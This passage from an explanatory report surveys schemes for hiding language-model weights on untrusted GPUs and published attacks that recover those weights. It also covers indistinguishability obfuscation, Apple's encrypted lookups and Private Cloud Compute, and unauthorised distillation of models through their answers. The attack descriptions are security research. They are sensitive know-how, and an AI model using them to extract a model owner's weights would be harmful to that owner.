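Activation functions complicate this. Suppose the true values are −3 and 5. Multiplying them by Q gives 2 and 9, and ReLU leaves both unchanged when it should have turned the −3 into 0. For this step, Amulet converts the mixture into a shuffled list in which each true value appears several times, multiplied by different secret positive numbers. Negative values stay negative, so ReLU works correctly, and Amulet then restores the mixture.

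### Amulet and MirageNet

Amulet took about 2.9 times as long as an unprotected GPU on GPT-2 models and up to 4.8 times as long on image models, with the same predictions. These times exclude making the fresh masks that the TEE needs for every run, which took 0.7 seconds for the smallest GPT-2. The TEE can make masks while the laptop is idle, but Mao and colleagues used GPT-2 to classify sentences, which needs only one run per sentence. If writing text needed fresh masks for every token, a 100-token answer would need more than a minute of preparation. The disguised models are also larger. ResNet-152, an image model, grew from 223 to 677 MB.

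Mao and colleagues present theorems stating that the disguised weights carry no information about the original ones, as with a one-time pad. This can't be literally true, because a matrix of zeros is still a matrix of zeros after multiplication, and larger weights tend to produce larger disguised weights. Amulet's equations also expose the model's true attention scores to the GPU, with only the order of the tokens shuffled. These scores measure how strongly each token bears on every other.

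These leaks don't show that anyone can recover the weights, but they mean that Amulet's security depends on how hard the leaks are to exploit. The theorems don't address that question, and the tests don't settle it. Mao and colleagues compared the statistics of the weights before and after the disguise and measured speed, accuracy, preparation time and storage, but they didn't test resistance to an actual attack.

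Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) did run attacks in *MirageNet*, on a scheme for image models. These models use filters, which are small grids of weights that slide across a picture. The scheme splits each filter into its own remainder and a secret combination of patterns shared by the whole layer. For example, it might replace a weight of 7 with 4 + 0.5 × 6. The GPU computes with the 4 and the 6 separately, and the TEE combines the results using the 0.5, which only it holds. The scheme also adds decoy filters and shuffles the order.

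It processed about 71 per cent as many images per second as a TEE and GPU working together without this disguise, while GroupCover, an earlier scheme, reached 56 per cent. Accuracy didn't change.

Zheng and colleagues measured security by comparing the accuracy of a stolen copy with that of a "black-box" copy, which an attacker trains without using the disguised weights. With no protection, the stolen copy was 2.6 times as accurate as the black-box one. The ratio was 1.14 with GroupCover and 0.56 with the new scheme. A ratio below 1 shows that the attack failed, but not that the model was safer than with its weights completely hidden, because an attacker could ignore the disguised weights and get a ratio of 1.

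The paper also seems unfinished. The abstract's main claim is a 16 per cent reduction in overhead, but there is a note beside it to insert the actual value. The paper's figures need independent confirmation.

### How a public base model helps the attacker

Companies often build a specialised model by taking a public one and training it a little further on private data. This fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so an attacker who downloads the public model already has weights close to the secret ones.

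This makes simple scrambling easy to reverse. For example, a scheme might swap two columns of weights and multiply one by 10 and the other by 2.

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | (3, 4) | (5, −1) |
| Private model | (3.1, 3.9) | (5.2, −1.1) |
| Disguised private model | (52, −11) | (6.2, 7.8) |

Each disguised column still points in almost the same direction as its public counterpart, although the numbers look quite different. In (52, −11), the second number is −0.21 times the first, close to the −0.2 in (5, −1). In (6.2, 7.8), it is 1.26 times the first, close to the 1.33 in (3, 4). Anyone who compares the disguised columns with the public ones can undo the swap. In 2025, Wang and colleagues showed that five widely used schemes preserve directions in this way.

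The same researchers proposed a remedy, ArrowCloak, which also adds a different multiple of one secret vector to each column. This changes the columns' directions, and the TEE can still undo it with little computation. ArrowCloak reduced the success of the researchers' own attack almost to the black-box level.

A year later, *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) broke the scheme. Suppose each column has three numbers and the secret vector is (0, 0, 1). The additions then change only the third number in each column, so the first two still match the public model. A real secret vector can point in any direction, but nearly every disguised column contains some of it, so it stands out when an attacker analyses the whole matrix. The attacker can then remove that direction and match what remains to the public model.

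In six tests with different models and tasks, the attack matched at least 99.92 per cent of the hidden columns. The rebuilt classifiers gave the same answer as the originals on 94 to 99.5 per cent of test inputs. The attack needed only the public model and the disguised weights, and made no queries to the secret model.

Adding multiples of many secret vectors instead of one can make the rebuilt model useless, but the TEE then does more work than if it had computed the layer without the GPU. Liu and colleagues tested this disguise on BERT-base with a task that has two possible answers. The rebuilt model agreed with the original on 95.5 per cent of inputs with 64 secret vectors, and on 48 per cent, no better than guessing, with 512. For a 768 by 768 matrix, removing 512 vectors takes the TEE about 786,000 multiplications per token, compared with 590,000 to do the original multiplication itself.

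Regularly replacing the disguise takes time, because the TEE has to generate new random numbers and work out how to remove their effect. Some designs save time by preparing a fixed set of random vectors and combining them repeatedly. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes an attack that exposes all the weights of a model protected this way, one layer at a time.

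### Resembling a hard problem

ArrowCloak's designers had argued that recovering the weights was as hard as learning with errors (LWE), the lattice problem behind most FHE. They wrote the relation between the public and the disguised weights in the form of an LWE equation, with the changes from fine-tuning as the small errors.

Liu and colleagues found that the argument ran in the wrong direction. A proof that ArrowCloak is as hard to break as LWE must show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. Writing ArrowCloak as an LWE-like equation doesn't show this, because easy problems, such as LWE without errors, can take the same form.

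LWE also needs a uniformly random table and errors chosen independently of it, but ArrowCloak derives both from the same private weights. The designers multiplied all the quantities by a large number to turn them into whole numbers, which left an extra factor on one side of the equation. These mistakes invalidated the security argument but didn't by themselves provide a way to break the scheme. The attack came from the separate observation about the shared direction.

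### Four building blocks with the same weakness

Zhou and colleagues found that four building blocks account for how seven published schemes disguise their weights.

| Building block | What it does to the weights | Schemes that use it | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Changes the order of the columns | TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak | The direction of every column |
| Scaling | Multiplies columns by secret numbers | Soter, TSQP, ArrowCloak | The direction of every column |
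| Sparse mask | Changes a few individual weights | NNSplitter, Magnitude | Almost every weight |
| Low-rank mask | Adds multiples of a few secret vectors | LoRO, ArrowCloak | Everything outside those few directions |

Using more blocks or repeating them doesn't help much. Two shuffles in a row amount to one, and so do two scalings. Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of the four blocks, in any order, is equivalent to adding one sparse and one low-rank mask, then scaling and shuffling once. This let them design a single attack, Collapse, against this general form.

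They tested it on the general form and on five of the schemes: NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak. The four models had between 86 million and 1.54 billion parameters. All five schemes failed almost completely. For each one, the stolen copies averaged 90 to 91 per cent accuracy, compared with 91.1 per cent when the attacker had the undisguised weights and 62.5 per cent for black-box copies.

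Changing the masks frequently can weaken the protection, because each change gives the attacker another masked copy of the same weights. Collapse compares four such copies to separate the masks from the weights.

Zhou and colleagues conclude from this that a scheme has to hide the directions of both columns and rows. Their own scheme does so by mixing a few columns together, then a few rows, in a way the TEE can quickly reverse. It reduced the average accuracy of stolen copies to the black-box level.

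In one of the nine tests behind this average, the stolen copy was still 1.31 times as accurate as the black-box copy, while in three others it was less accurate. If the attacker had used the better of the two copies each time, the average ratio would have been about 1.06. More importantly, Zhou and colleagues tested the proposal only against Collapse, an attack they had designed for other schemes, and they don't claim that the proposal is secure in general. Hiding both kinds of direction is necessary to stop this type of attack, but nobody has shown that it is sufficient.

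Amulet appears to meet the condition because it mixes all the rows and columns, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test it. GroupCover mixes columns only within groups of similar ones. Zhou and colleagues point out that the public base model may help an attacker guess the groups.

The new proposal's prototype was also slow. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds for a 768-token input, of which the GPU spent about 5 milliseconds computing. Most of the remaining time went to moving data and undoing the scrambling. BERT-base has 12 blocks, so the whole model would take about 11 seconds. Per token, that is slower than FuseFSS, the two-server MPC system, which gives full cryptographic protection. The comparison is unfair to the proposal, since its prototype ran in Python and FuseFSS needs two GPU servers and a large supply of prepared keys. But it shows that scrambled models aren't necessarily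 fast.

Some designs don't use trusted hardware. Song, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning as a Service*, multiply a layer's weights by a secret number and cancel it in a later layer. They split the cancelling number into two factors and put one in the model and the other in the user's key. For example, if the layer's weights are halved, the cancelling number is 2, which might be split into 1.25 in the model and 1.6 in the key. Without the key's factor, the model gives wrong answers.

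This resembles OML's goal of a model that works only with the owner's permission. But the scheme relies on authorised users not to share their keys, and scaling leaves every direction visible. An attacker with the right public base model would have a good starting point for guessing the missing numbers.

Surviving the attacks known when a scheme appears is weak evidence that the scheme is secure, because a failed attack shows only that one method doesn't work. In its designers' tests, ArrowCloak withstood the best attack of 2025, which they had invented themselves, but it was broken about a year later. Each new way of scrambling weights also starts with almost no record of failed attacks, unlike LWE.

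### Obfuscation with proofs

Cryptographers have a separate line of research on obfuscation that starts from exact definitions. Under the strongest, virtual black-box obfuscation, people who have the obfuscated program could learn nothing from it that they couldn't learn by giving it inputs and looking at the outputs.

In 2001 Boaz Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program. They did so by constructing a program that reveals its own secrets. Suppose a program contains two secret numbers, 58 and 31, and has two functions.

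- Given a number, it returns 31 if the number is 58, and 0 otherwise.
- Given another program, it runs that program on 58. If the result is 31, it reveals both secrets.

Someone who can only send inputs will almost never find the secrets, provided the numbers are long enough. But anyone who has a working copy of the program can give it to itself as input. The copy returns 31 for 58, so the program reveals both secrets. This works however well the copy is obfuscated, because the trick uses only what the program does. (The full proof needs more care, since a circuit with a fixed input length can't read a complete description of itself.)

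Nobody would write such a program for practical use, but the result rules out a general method for obfuscating whatever program an owner supplies. It doesn't show that language models are impossible to obfuscate.

The same paper therefore defined a weaker goal, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, or iO. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) gives the modern form. Take any two circuits C₀ and C₁ that have the same size and give the same output for every input. For every efficient test D, the difference

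|Pr[D(iO(C₀)) = 1] − Pr[D(iO(C₁)) = 1]|

must be negligible. In other words, nobody can tell which of the two circuits the obfuscated program came from. For example, x² − 1 and (x − 1)(x + 1) always give the same result, so after obfuscation (and some padding to make them equally long) they should look alike.

Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees less than it seems to. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) repeats an observation by Barak and colleagues about an obfuscator that is far too slow to use. Given a circuit, it lists all circuits of the same size that compute the same function, in a fixed order, and returns the first. It satisfies the definition perfectly because it returns the same result for any two equivalent circuits of the same size. But if the first circuit on the list openly displays a secret, the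 obfuscated program does too.

For years, proposed constructions of iO relied on new assumptions, and researchers broke many of them. In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai constructed iO from four better-studied assumptions, including LWE and one about elliptic curves that a large quantum computer would break. Researchers have proposed versions meant to resist quantum computers, but the 2025 version described in the paper on attribute-based encryption needs both a new variant of LWE and NTRU, an assumption about structured lattices. Confidence in structured lattices fell somewhat after Anthropic's results in November.

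The overhead of iO is still prohibitive. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (Muraleedharan, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents circuits for digital signatures whose keys work only once. The security of these signatures depends on iO, but the researchers left the obfuscation out. They found the overhead too large for their circuits even with the best recent method, in which the size of the obfuscated program grows only slightly faster than that of the original.

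Obfuscating a language model would be a much larger job. Producing one token with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion multiplications, and each needs at least a hundred logic gates, for a total of at least 800 billion gates before obfuscation. Nobody seems to have published a running time for iO on anything near this scale.

### Does the OML theorem hold?

Cheng and OML's other designers state as a theorem that iO would be enough to build it, provided nobody can forge the permission tokens. The owner uses iO to obfuscate the simple program that returns noise unless it receives a valid token, then publishes the result.

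If provable obfuscation worked, a hospital could read the model's answers immediately, without relying on a trusted chip or waiting for the owner to decrypt them, as the FHE version requires.

The part of the proof about forged tokens is sound, as long as the noise never comes close to the right answer. Obfuscation doesn't change what the program does, so if a user found a token that produced a good answer without the owner's permission, the original program would accept that token too, and the user would have forged a signature.

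The designers' argument that the check cannot be removed has a gap. They compare the simple program, C₀, with an equivalent program, C₁, in which the check and the model are supposedly too entangled to separate. The obfuscated versions look alike, so a method that removes the check from one should also work on the other. The designers call this a contradiction, but it is one only if nobody can remove the check from the obfuscated C₁, which is what they set out to prove.

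The slow obfuscator that returns the first circuit on a list shows the problem more clearly, because it turns C₀ and C₁ into the same file. If someone can remove the check from that file, the method works whichever program the file came from, and this doesn't contradict the definition of iO. The proof also doesn't show that a suitable C₁ exists. For Barak's program none does, because every working copy reveals the secrets.

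The theorem's conclusion can still hold for real models despite the gap. If the permission check is designed differently, iO can provably hide the weights from someone who has no permission at all. Suppose the owner uses a single 128-bit password and a public function G that stretches it into a 256-bit string, y. The program contains y and runs the model only when G turns the user's password into y. The argument that this hides the weights has three steps.

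1. If G is a good pseudorandom generator, nobody without the password can tell y from a random 256-bit string. Replacing y with a random string therefore makes no noticeable difference to the obfuscated program.
2. There are 2²⁵⁶ such strings but only 2¹²⁸ passwords, so a random string almost certainly has no password. The program containing it always returns noise.
3. A program of the same size that contains no model and always returns the same noise is equivalent to it. By the definition of iO, their obfuscated versions look alike.

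Someone without the password therefore can't tell the published file from one without weights, so they can't extract the weights. This protection depends on both iO and G. *A New Approach to Arguments of Quantum Knowledge* (2025) cites a similar result, in which iO hides the one input that a program recognises, but only when combined with one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse.

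A single password would not be enough for OML, because a buyer could run the model forever and share the password. With a separate token for each input, the published program has to work on every input for which the owner might sell a token, so the owner can't simply replace the model with noise in the proof. A complete proof would have to show that tokens for some inputs don't help a user run the model on others, beyond what the purchased answers reveal. It would probably need a special signature scheme and stronger assumptions about iO.

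## Apple's two choices: homomorphic encryption for lookups, hardened servers for language models

Provable obfuscation is still far too slow for a language model, but homomorphic encryption, which is also computationally demanding, already works on iPhones, where it helps identify callers and recognise landmarks in photos. When an iPhone needs a large language model, however, Apple's servers decrypt the request, and Apple relies on hardware and strict procedures to keep it private. Because one company built both systems, comparing them gives a good idea of where cryptography becomes impractical.

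### Identifying a caller without revealing the number

Live Caller ID Lookup, which arrived with iOS 18, lets an app show who is calling or warn that a call is probably spam. The app's developer keeps the database on its own server, so with an ordinary lookup the developer would learn who was calling whom.

The phone could avoid this by downloading the whole database, but Boemer, Tarbe and Rishi, in *Announcing Swift Homomorphic Encryption*, point out that this works only for small databases that rarely change. Apple uses private information retrieval instead. Suppose the database holds the values 3, 8, 5 and 9, and the phone needs the third. It encrypts the list (0, 0, 1, 0). The server multiplies each value by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results:

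0·3 + 0·8 + 1·5 + 0·9 = 5.

The server gets an encryption of 5, which only the phone can decrypt. The server has to include all four values, because skipping one would require knowing that the phone didn't need it.

A large database would need a very long list, so the server arranges the values in a grid. The phone sends a compact ciphertext that the server expands into two short encrypted lists, one for the row and one for the column. If the rows are (3, 8) and (5, 9), the lists for the value 5 are (0, 1) and (1, 0). The first selects the row (5, 9), and the second selects the 5. This takes two successive multiplications, the second between two ciphertexts.

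The shape of the grid affects the speed. Asi, Boemer and colleagues (2024), in *Wally*, a paper mostly by Apple researchers, measured the operations on one processor core. Multiplying a ciphertext by known numbers took 0.02 milliseconds, multiplying two ciphertexts took 2.5, and each step in expanding the lists took 0.5. With r rows and c columns, and one ciphertext's worth of data in each cell, a lookup takes about

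0.02·rc + 0.5·(r + c) + 2.5·c milliseconds.

For 10,000 cells, a square grid takes 550 milliseconds, while a grid with 250 rows and 40 columns takes 445 because it needs fewer multiplications between ciphertexts.

The encryption hides the caller's number, but the developer could still see which phone sent the query. Apple's *Understanding how Live Caller ID Lookup preserves privacy* explains that the query passes through two relays, run by different organisations, which remove the phone's IP address. An anonymous token shows that the query comes from a registered user without revealing which one. Apple now offers other developers the same system for filtering web addresses, as *Verify identity and establish trust* describes.

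### Finding a landmark in a photo

Enhanced Visual Search labels photos with the landmarks in them, so users can find their pictures of the Brandenburg Gate by typing its name. A model on the phone picks out the part of a photo that may show a landmark and turns it into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar images. The phone rounds each number to 8 bits, encrypts the list and sends it to Apple.

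The server compares the encrypted embedding with those of known landmarks by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the results. If the photo's embedding is (3, 1) and three landmarks have (2, 0), (0, 4) and (3, 2), the scores are 6, 4 and 11. The server returns the encrypted scores with the landmarks' names. The phone decrypts the scores and uses them, along with location data stored on the phone, to choose the best match. It helps that the phone makes this choice, because comparing numbers is difficult under encryption. The server never has to do more than one multiplication in a row, and it needs no bootstrapping.

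Comparing the photo with every landmark would still take too long, so Apple divides the database into groups of similar landmarks. The phone stores the centre of each group, finds the one closest to its photo, and tells the server which group to search. The server has to see the group's number, which gives it a hint about the photo. To make the hint less useful, the phone sends its queries through an outside relay and mixes in fake ones.

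Apple measures the remaining leak with *differential privacy*. Take any two photo libraries A and B that a user might have, and any set S of things the server might observe. The definition requires that

Pr[S | A] ≤ e^ε · Pr[S | B] + δ.

Apple sets ε to 0.8 and δ to one in a million for each user's library. Since e^0.8 is about 2.2, someone who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that a user had library A rather than B could raise that estimate to at most about 2.2 per cent by watching the server, apart from the small allowance δ.

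Asi and colleagues tested the method on 3.2 million web passages instead of landmarks. They compared it with Tiptoe, a system that hides even the group but requires the server to process the whole database for every query. The figures assume a service with 10,000 processor cores.

| | Tiptoe | Wally, searching one group | Wally, searching five groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries per second | 909 | 25,974 | 6,667 |
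| Data exchanged per query | 17.4 MB | 0.56 MB | 2.6 MB |
| Accuracy score (1 is perfect) | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Asi and colleagues simulated Tiptoe under assumptions that favoured it, and Wally still handled 7 to 29 times as many queries. It does this by accepting a weaker guarantee for the group number, one that holds only if the relay does not collude with the server. If they colluded, Apple could link the group numbers to a phone, but the embedding would stay encrypted. Apple's cryptographic feature therefore also relies on a trust assumption to save computation.

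Wally also needs many users at once, because each user's fake queries help hide the others' real ones. Each phone sends its queries at random moments during a batch, which lasted 20 seconds to two minutes in this test. That is fine for labelling photos in the background, but much too slow for identifying a caller while the phone rings. Apple's article on the landmark feature gives privacy settings but no timings, so the live service may be faster or slower.

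### Servers that Apple's own staff should not be able to read

A phone can run small language models itself. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) traced what happened when Apple's Notes app summarised a text. The phone forwards a request to Apple's servers only if its own models cannot handle that type of request.

Those servers are called Private Cloud Compute (PCC). Apple's 2024 design, *Private Cloud Compute*, requires them to use personal data only to answer the request and then delete it. It also allows staff no special access, even during an emergency. The servers therefore have no remote login or general-purpose logging, and only measurements that Apple has approved in advance can leave them. At each restart, a security processor called the Secure Enclave generates new random encryption keys for the data disk, which makes anything written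 earlier unreadable.

Unlike Intel and AMD, Apple plans for physical attacks. It assumes that a skilled attacker with access to a server might read its data, so it tries to prevent the attacker from targeting a particular user. The phone leaves the user's identity out of the routing information, sends the request through an outside relay and encrypts it for only a few servers. The machine that proposes those servers doesn't receive the user's identity. These measures make it hard to steer one person's requests to a compromised server, which an ordinary cloud company could easily do.

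Suppose an attacker controls 5 of 10,000 servers and each phone encrypts a request for 20 of them (invented figures). The chance that the attacker can decrypt a given request is at most

1 − 0.9995²⁰ = 0.01,

or 1 per cent. Over 500 requests, the chance that at least one is exposed rises to 99 per cent. The method therefore makes it difficult to spy on a chosen person, but doesn't stop an attacker from reading a few requests at random, and a request may itself contain the user's name.

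Apple also has to check that a request comes from a genuine customer without learning which one. It does this with blind signatures. In an example with very small numbers, Apple publishes 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. Raising a number to the 7th power undoes raising it to the 3rd, if one keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33.

1. The phone creates the token 5 and picks a random number, 2. It computes 5 · 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7, and sends the 7 to Apple.
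2. Apple signs it by computing 7⁷, which leaves a remainder of 28, and returns the 28.
3. The phone divides 28 by its random number and gets 14, which is Apple's signature on the token 5. Anyone can check this, because 14³ = 2,744 leaves a remainder of 5.

Apple has seen only 7 and 28. When the phone later presents the token 5 with the signature 14, Apple can tell that the signature is valid but not whose it is, because almost any other token could have produced the 7 with a different random number. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple's phones follow the published protocol overall but deviate in how they use their one-time tokens. They warn that some design choices could unintentionally expose private information.

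### A public log of server software

An attestation identifies the software on a server, but a phone also needs a way to check whether to accept that software. Apple publishes the measurements of all PCC software in a log that it can add to but cannot delete from without detection. Such logs typically compute a hash from all the entries, so deleting an old entry would produce a mismatch with hashes other people had saved. A phone encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements appear in the log.

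If Apple wanted to run a version of its server software that copied users' prompts, it would have to log that version first. As long as phones and researchers see the same log, the entry would remain as evidence. Apple could still run such software, but doing so secretly would be much riskier.

The evidence may come late, because Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish a software version after logging it. Apple also publishes source code for only part of the system. Dittmar and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot reproduce the finished programs from source code, so researchers have to work out what the programs do from machine code, which is slow and makes it easier to miss something.

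Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for researchers, including a simulated server that runs on a Mac, and SecurityWeek reports rewards of $50,000 to $1 million for serious flaws. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that one researcher used these tools to find a flaw in the server software that undermined its privacy guarantees, and received $150,000. The discovery shows that outside inspection can work, and that software Apple had presented as exceptionally secure contained a serious mistake.

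Dittmar and colleagues sent about 40,000 requests to PCC during their tests and reported every finding to Apple before publication. Apple's response to them was more limited. It clarified its documentation but left the protocol unchanged.

### What a user still has to believe

Keeping lookups secret from the server depends mainly on Ring-LWE being hard to solve. Apple chose settings for 128-bit security against quantum computers, but did so before Anthropic published its algorithm in November. Wally uses a ring of degree n = 4,096, for which n^(log n) is 2¹⁴⁴, compared with 2²⁵⁶ for the larger rings in encrypted language models. The attack is still impractical, but the smaller ring leaves a smaller safety margin if someone improves the attack.

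PCC users have to trust the hardware much more. The Secure Enclave must keep its keys secret, and nobody must tamper with the server before it reaches the data centre. Apple takes high-resolution images of the components before sealing each server, then checks the server again on arrival while an outside observer monitors. Apple issues the certificate that phones require only after this check. Users can check the certificate, but not whether Apple inspected the server properly.

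Outside auditors examine this process, and Apple publishes a new report every quarter. The audits cover the preparation and continued checking of servers, not the AI services that run on them. Apple's system description for the audit to April 2026 says that some servers are in buildings run by other companies, and that the auditors did not examine physical security there. Instead, Apple reviews those companies' audit reports once a year.

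Neither system protects users against a completely dishonest Apple, because Apple also writes the phone's software. An update could copy a photo or a prompt before the phone encrypted it. Homomorphic encryption cannot prevent this, though such an update would be risky for Apple because researchers can inspect iPhones.

### Siri on Google's servers

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. In January, Apple and Google announced that Apple's next models would be based on Google's Gemini (Shrivastava, *Apple AI now runs on Google, Nvidia tech*). In June, Apple presented a rebuilt Siri that can search a user's emails, messages and photos and act in other apps. The new Siri uses a custom Gemini model and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, according to *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026).

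Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, now run on Google Cloud servers with NVIDIA GPUs, Intel processors using TDX, and Titan, Google's own security chip. Apple still controls the software, and its phones accept only versions it has approved. *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says that Google and Apple also developed an open-source version of the software that manages these servers.

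The change adds to the companies a user has to trust, and it brings in TDX, which researchers have broken with physical attacks. To defend against this, Apple keeps a permanent, verifiable register of every Google server in the system. For parts that could leak user data, Apple also requires the attestation to rest on security chips or keys from at least two independent vendors. A stolen Intel attestation key would therefore not be enough to pass off another computer as a PCC server.

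These defences probably work better against an outside thief than against Google. Google has physical access to the Intel processors and makes the Titan chip, so if Titan is the second source of trust, a dishonest Google would control one source and could attack the other. This is an inference from the published design. Apple says it also requires management software that can be inspected and that privileged users cannot access.

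MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026) reported that the protections were not yet fully in place at the June launch. Apple planned to add them gradually during a summer preview and publish a fuller security guide later in the year. It is unclear whether all the protections are now working.

Apple's older servers may not have been able to offer a good enough model. Dittmar and colleagues found that the earlier PCC model handled its intended tasks well but was behind the best competitors. Shrivastava attributes the move to Google and NVIDIA largely to capability and scale. If that is right, Apple accepted more trust assumptions in return for a better Siri.

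### Why the line falls where it does

Apple gave part of its reasoning in 2024, when it said that a server running a large model "requires unencrypted access" to the user's request, which rules out end-to-end encryption. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) made the more careful argument that homomorphic encryption did not yet scale to language models. The 2026 systems can run Llama-3-8B on encrypted prompts, so unencrypted access is not strictly necessary, but they are far too slow for Siri, which still needs it in practice.

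Apple does not give a general rule for choosing between the two methods, so we have to infer the rest from how they differ. Wally's test database has about 12,500 entries per group and 192 numbers per entry, so searching one group takes 2.4 million multiplications. The table compares this with Llama-3-8B because Apple has not published comparable figures for its own models.

| | Landmark search | Language model |
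|---|---|---|
| Multiplications | About 2.4 million per group searched | About 1 trillion to read 128 tokens |
| Multiplications in a row | 1 | More than 200, before adding those for softmax and other functions |
| Acceptable delay | Minutes, in the background | Seconds, while the user waits |
| Data | Part of a photo | Emails, messages, photos and notes |
| What the server can see | A group number, among fake queries | The whole request, inside protected hardware |

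Apple's choices fit the amount of computation and the number of multiplications in a row much better than they fit the sensitivity of the data or the limits on delay. A request to Siri can contain far more private information than a picture of a famous building, yet the picture gets the stronger protection. Delay doesn't fully explain the choices because a caller lookup has to finish while the phone is ringing and still uses homomorphic encryption.

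In Wally's tests, a landmark-style query took 0.385 seconds of core time, including the fake queries. Without encryption, 2.4 million multiplications would take roughly a millisecond, so the private version needs several hundred times as much computation. But at an assumed price of 5 cents per core-hour, a dollar still pays for about 187,000 private searches. The same dollar pays for processing about 11 encrypted prompts with Llama-3-8B.

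Apple's two systems are designed to protect only the user's data. In the landmark search, Apple's database is stored unencrypted on Apple's server. PCC's requirements concern personal data, and until 2026 Apple owned both the model and the machines, so it did not have to protect the model from the machines' operator. On Google's servers, the TEEs may also make Apple's weights harder to copy, but Apple does not list this among its goals, and Google supplied the technology behind the models. A model owner that wants to put its weights on a suspicious customer's premises can adopt Apple's public log and hardware checks, but it would not have the advantage of controlling the servers.

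## Copying a model through its answers

Someone who can't see a model's weights can still copy its behaviour by collecting enough of its answers and training another model on them. Each answer shows what the model does with one input, and the owner has to give authorised users correct answers to have anything to sell. Even ideal obfuscation would not prevent this copying, because it doesn't hide the outputs.

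### How many answers are enough

Cheng and OML's other designers prove that no version of OML can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited paid queries. If the number of possible inputs is finite, the attacker can buy a token for each one, run the model on it and record the answer in a table. The table then replaces the model and needs no tokens. A stronger cipher wouldn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't break any encryption.

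A model that diagnoses patients from eight yes-or-no symptoms has only 256 possible inputs, so an attacker could copy it by buying the answer to each one. Llama-3-8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, which allows about 10⁶⁵⁴ prompts of 128 tokens, too many for anyone to buy all the answers. An attacker has to buy a sample of answers and train a model to generalise from it.

A second theorem estimates how large the sample has to be. It treats answers as numbers between 0 and 1. The attacker gets the answers to N random inputs, then searches a known class of models for the one that fits them best. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the copy's average squared error is at most ε if

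N ≥ C · (d + log(1/δ)) / ε².

Here C is a constant and d, the pseudo-dimension, measures how flexible the class is. Straight lines have d = 2 because they can pass above or below two chosen points in every combination, but cannot do this for any three points. A more flexible class contains more models that fit a sample by chance, so the attacker needs more answers to rule them out.

The proof has three steps.

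1. With enough answers, every model in the class has nearly the same average error on the sample as on new inputs. The gap is at most a constant times √((d + log(1/δ))/N).
2. The secret model belongs to the class and fits the sample perfectly, so the attacker's best fit must also be perfect.
3. The copy's error on new inputs is therefore no larger than the gap. Setting the gap equal to ε and solving for N gives the formula.

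The theorem doesn't give values of C or d for a language model. For an order of magnitude, let C be 1 and let d be the number of parameters, 8 billion. (For deep networks, d is usually higher.) If ε is 0.01, the copy is typically off by about 0.1. If δ is also 0.01, its logarithm adds only 4.6 to the 8 billion. The attacker then needs

8 × 10⁹ / 0.01² = 8 × 10¹³,

or 80 trillion answers. At one cent each they would cost $800 billion, and at 1,000 answers a second they would take about 2,500 years to collect.

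OML concludes that an owner must keep the number of answers below this limit. Staying below it is necessary to stop the attacker in the theorem, but it doesn't guarantee safety, because the formula gives a number that is enough to copy the model, and fewer answers may also be enough. OML also notes that for models with yes-or-no answers, the requirement grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε². With the same values, that reduces 80 trillion to about 4 trillion.

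Real copiers also have advantages that the theorem leaves out. They usually start from a trained model, which has to learn only what the better one does differently. They choose informative prompts instead of random ones, and a single answer may contain hundreds of tokens of worked reasoning. Most importantly, they usually want only some of the model's abilities, such as sorting radiology reports.

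*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals*, a Reuters investigation published by NDTV, reports that in 2024 researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. For a model of that size, the formula gives 720 trillion answers, but the researchers were trying to improve Qwen, not to reproduce everything o1 could do.

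### The dispute over distillation

Training one model on another's answers is called distillation. Developers often use it on their own models to make a smaller, cheaper version. The developer sends prompts to the stronger model (the teacher), discards the bad answers and trains the weaker model (the student) to produce the good ones.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had done this to their models without permission. According to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries. Sixteen million is one five-millionth of the 80 trillion in the example above. At one cent each, 16 million answers would cost $160,000.

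The American government took up the complaint in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that a memo from Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused mainly Chinese groups of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions.

*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through millions of requests since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The advisory calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and states that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

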